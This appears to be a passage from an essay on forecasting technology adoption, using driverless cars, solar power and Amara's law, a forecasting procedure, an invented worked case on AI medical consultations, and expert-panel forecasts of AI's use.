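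Google's project, by then a separate company called Waymo, opened a driverless service to the public around Phoenix in October 2020. Ford closed its driverless-car venture in 2022. In February 2026, Waymo was giving about 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Its service is growing quickly but provides only roughly one in 10,000 of the trips Americans make.

These forecasts were wrong by different amounts because they predicted different events, though the public heard both men say that driverless cars were five years away. Brin was about three years too early, a modest error for a new technology. Zimmer was wrong by a factor of thousands, because reaching a majority of rides required driverless cars to work in every kind of city and weather, factories to build them in large numbers, and dozens of states and cities to allow them.

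Official forecasters made the opposite mistake about solar power. In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, and the International Energy Agency, which advises the governments of rich countries, projected 244 gigawatts for 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016 and had about 1,900 gigawatts by the end of 2024. The projection implied growth of about 12% a year, but capacity grew by about 40% a year until 2016. The agency raised its projections in later outlooks, but for years it kept projecting that annual installations would soon level off.

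The agency replied that its outlooks were scenarios based on governments' existing policies, not forecasts. That is a fair description, but anyone who planned around them still expected far too little solar power. The scenarios underestimated a feedback loop in which more sales led to bigger factories, cheaper panels and, in turn, more sales. Panels are small and standardised, and they could feed the existing grid.

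The error looks smaller for the energy system as a whole. Solar panels produced about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, and electricity is only part of all energy use. A forecaster in 2009 could have been badly wrong in saying that solar manufacturing would stop growing, yet right that solar power would still be a minor source of energy fifteen years later.

### Amara's law

The best-known rule about such errors is Amara's law, which states that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. It is named after Roy Amara, an American futurist who led the Institute for the Future.

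An S-curve can produce this pattern without any change of mood among forecasters. Suppose that a technology has reached 1% of its ceiling and has a takeover time of 20 years, but a forecaster expects it to gain two percentage points every year:

| Years from now | Straight-line forecast | Actual S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11% | 3% |
| 10 | 21% | 8% |
| 20 | 41% | 45% |
| 30 | 61% | 88% |

The forecast is far too high for a decade and then too low, but this pattern depends on the slope of the line. A forecaster who extended the first year's actual growth, about 0.2 points, would predict too little adoption throughout, which is close to what happened with solar power. One who expected five points a year would predict too much until the technology had almost finished spreading.

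Amara's law is therefore a claim about what forecasters usually do, and it needs testing on forecasts recorded in advance. A fair test would use forecasters who published both a near-term and a long-term figure for the same technology, and would divide each figure by the actual outcome. If the law holds, the ratio will usually be above one for the near date and below one for the distant date.

No study described here has done this, but some of the evidence is relevant. The promises about driverless cars and the online-shopping forecasts made at the height of the boom fit the claim that people overestimate change in the short run. The solar outlook does not, since steady growth towards its 2030 figure would have produced only about 50 gigawatts by 2016, a fifth of the real total. American nuclear forecasts contradict the claim that people underestimate change in the long run, because the official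 figures of 1974 were still about ten times too high after 25 years. Kurzweil's record is also evidence against it. His forecasts for twenty years ahead should have been too cautious, but a far larger share of them were false than of his forecasts for ten years ahead.

Mullins found that long-range forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early. This seems to count against both halves of the law, but the finding covers only the 236 of 423 events that had happened. Many of the other 187 were presumably events that forecasters expected but that still have not happened, so leaving them out hides some of the optimism. The RAND experts' forecasts show how much this matters. Those that came true did so on average six years earlier than predicted, but about two-thirds had not come true at all.

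People probably find Amara's law convincing because they apply it to technologies that succeeded. The internet fits the law because it disappointed investors in 2001 and then changed daily life. Few people mention household nuclear reactors, whose effect forecasters overestimated in both the short and the long run. A forecaster who uses the law to defend a disappointing technology is assuming that it will eventually succeed.

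### A procedure for forecasters

These errors suggest a way of working, which also draws on the lags measured for earlier technologies:

1. Name an event that a stranger could check, with a place, a quantity and a date. "Driverless cars arrive" could mean Brin's forecast or Zimmer's.
2. Forecast when the technology will be capable of the task separately from when people will use it. Say where it has to work, since a car that can drive itself around Phoenix may not manage a winter in Boston.
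3. Choose a reference class, the set of past cases from which to take a starting estimate. For most products this means deciding between add-ons and new systems. If it is unclear which applies, divide the probability between them.
4. List the complementary changes, and beside each one write who has to make it and how long similar changes took before. Look for the slowest one that has no workaround. Add delays together only where one change has to wait for another.
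5. Take off the list whatever already exists, such as connections, equipment, skills and permissions. But an estimate that started from add-ons already allows for this, so do not shorten it again.
6. Give probabilities for several dates instead of a single year, and write down what evidence would change them.

Forecasters can use steps three and four to check each other, because the reference class gives an estimate based on other cases and the list gives one based on the case itself. If the list gives three years and the reference class gives thirty, either the case is unusual or the list is incomplete. Brown and Duguid's warning about tunnel vision is a reason to look for missing items first.

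### A worked case

Suppose a forecaster wants to know how soon AI will handle routine medical consultations in the United States without a doctor. The forecaster must define "routine", perhaps as visits for a fixed list of common complaints. The forecaster assumes that AI will eventually handle 80% of these consultations and asks whether it will handle half that share, 40%, by the end of 2045.

Suppose AI becomes able to do this safely in ordinary clinics in 2030, and regulators and insurers need until 2032 to let it reach 1% of its eventual level of use. These dates and the probabilities below are invented.

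The reference class is uncertain. AI could be an add-on to the video appointments, electronic records and pharmacies that patients already use. In that case a takeover time of 8 years is reasonable, close to the pace at which American businesses have been starting to use AI. Or it could need a new system of licences, malpractice law, payment rules and places where someone can take a blood sample. Then 35 years is more realistic, since electric motors took about 30 years in American factories and online shopping may take about as long. The climb from 1% to half of final use lasts about 1.05 takeover times, which gives:

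| | Add-on (8 years) | New system (35 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Half of final use | 2040 | 2069 |
| Share of final use in 2036 | 8% | 2% |
| Share of final use in 2045 | 93% | 5% |

The two classes give dates 29 years apart for when AI reaches half of its final use. Assuming that AI becomes capable in 2032 rather than 2030 moves each date by only two years. Forecasters who spend most of their effort predicting when AI will become capable may be working on the less important question.

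To get a probability, the forecaster needs the longest takeover time that would still make the deadline. There are 13 years between 2032 and 2045, so the limit is 13/1.046, or about 12.4 years. Not every add-on takes exactly 8 years and not every new system takes 35. Suppose that 80% of add-ons and 5% of new systems spread within the limit. If w is the probability that AI consultations will behave like an add-on, then

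P(half of final use by 2045) = 0.80 × w + 0.05 × (1 − w)

This comes to 20% if w is 0.2, about 43% if w is 0.5, and 65% if w is 0.8.

The starting date is uncertain too. Suppose there is a 30% chance that safety problems or a change in the law delay the 1% mark until 2042. Reaching half of final use by 2045 would then require a takeover time of less than three years, which is rare enough to treat as impossible. With w at 0.5, the probability falls to 0.7 × 43%, or about 30%.

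Averaging the two curves instead would be a mistake. With equal weights and no delay, the expected share in 2045 is 49% of final use. But under one class AI will have almost finished spreading by then, and under the other it will have hardly begun, so 49% is one of the less likely outcomes. A medical school planning how many doctors to train needs to know about both possibilities.

A count of consultations in 2036 could also help the forecaster judge, well before 2045, whether AI is behaving like an add-on or needs a new system. If use reaches 1% of its final level in 2032, it should be at about 8% four years later in the first case and about 2% in the second. Wider effects, such as shorter waits or fewer jobs for doctors, need their own forecasts, because clinics might use the time they save to see more patients.

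### If the technology is unlike any before

Some people would reject the whole calculation. They argue that past lags do not constrain a new kind of technology, and that a machine able to reason, write software and explain itself to its users has no proper reference class, because earlier technologies such as canals, tractors and web shops could not help with their own adoption.

Past cases cannot rule out that a new technology will be adopted faster. But a good part of past delay came from outside the technology itself, such as the working life of old equipment, the time needed to collect evidence of safety, and the need for many people to agree. A new kind of machine is still subject to these delays. People also thought the internet had spread faster than earlier technologies, but Hannemyr counted its years and radio's from comparable starting points and found that it had taken about as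 long.

A forecaster can accept part of the objection by adding a third class for technologies that break the pattern. Suppose that such a technology would have a takeover time of about three years, and that the forecaster gives this a 10% chance, leaving the other two classes with equal shares of the rest. If it has a 95% chance of meeting the 2045 deadline, the probability, before allowing for a late start, rises from 43% to

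0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 42.5%, or about 48%

Including the third class matters more for earlier dates. To reach half of final use by 2038, AI would need a takeover time of under six years. If a fifth of add-ons and no new systems spread that quickly, the first two classes give a probability of 10%. If the third class has a 90% chance of spreading that quickly, including it raises the total to 18%. Someone preparing for the next decade should therefore think harder about the third class than someone preparing for the middle of the century.

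The weight a forecaster gives this objection should also change with the evidence. Keeping it at 10% whatever happens would in effect ignore the objection. Fast growth in the number of people who chat with an AI model is weak evidence for raising the weight, because chatting requires so little from anyone else. The evidence would be much stronger if AI spread within three or four years through work that had needed new licences, new insurance and the reorganisation of many separate employers. If adoption kept stalling at those requirements while AI's abilities improved, the weight should fall.

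### What expert panels expect of AI

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked panels to forecast both AI's capabilities and its use. In a 2022 tournament, it asked for the probability that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. AI experts gave 8.6% on average. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier tournaments, gave 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated short-run progress in this case, but one event cannot show that a panel is biased, since things with a 9% chance sometimes happen.

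In 2025 the institute began surveying a panel of more than 300 computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work in the AI industry. Their median view was that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as electricity or the car. This forecast is almost impossible to score, because historians still disagree about how much electricity mattered.

Another of the panel's forecasts is much easier to check. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030. Extending the growth in this share between November 2024 and May 2026 along a logistic curve gives about 30% at the end of 2030 if AI can eventually assist with all work hours, and about 17% if it can assist with at most 20% of them.

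The panel's median is therefore close to the low-ceiling curve, but the experts may instead have expected AI to spread through all work more slowly than it has so far, with a takeover time of about 16 years rather than the 12 that recent growth implies. The two explanations lead to very different forecasts for the 2040s. In mid-2028, the high-ceiling curve gives 14% of work hours and the low-ceiling curve 12%, a difference that surveys could easily miss. By the end of 2030, the gap should be wide enough to measure.
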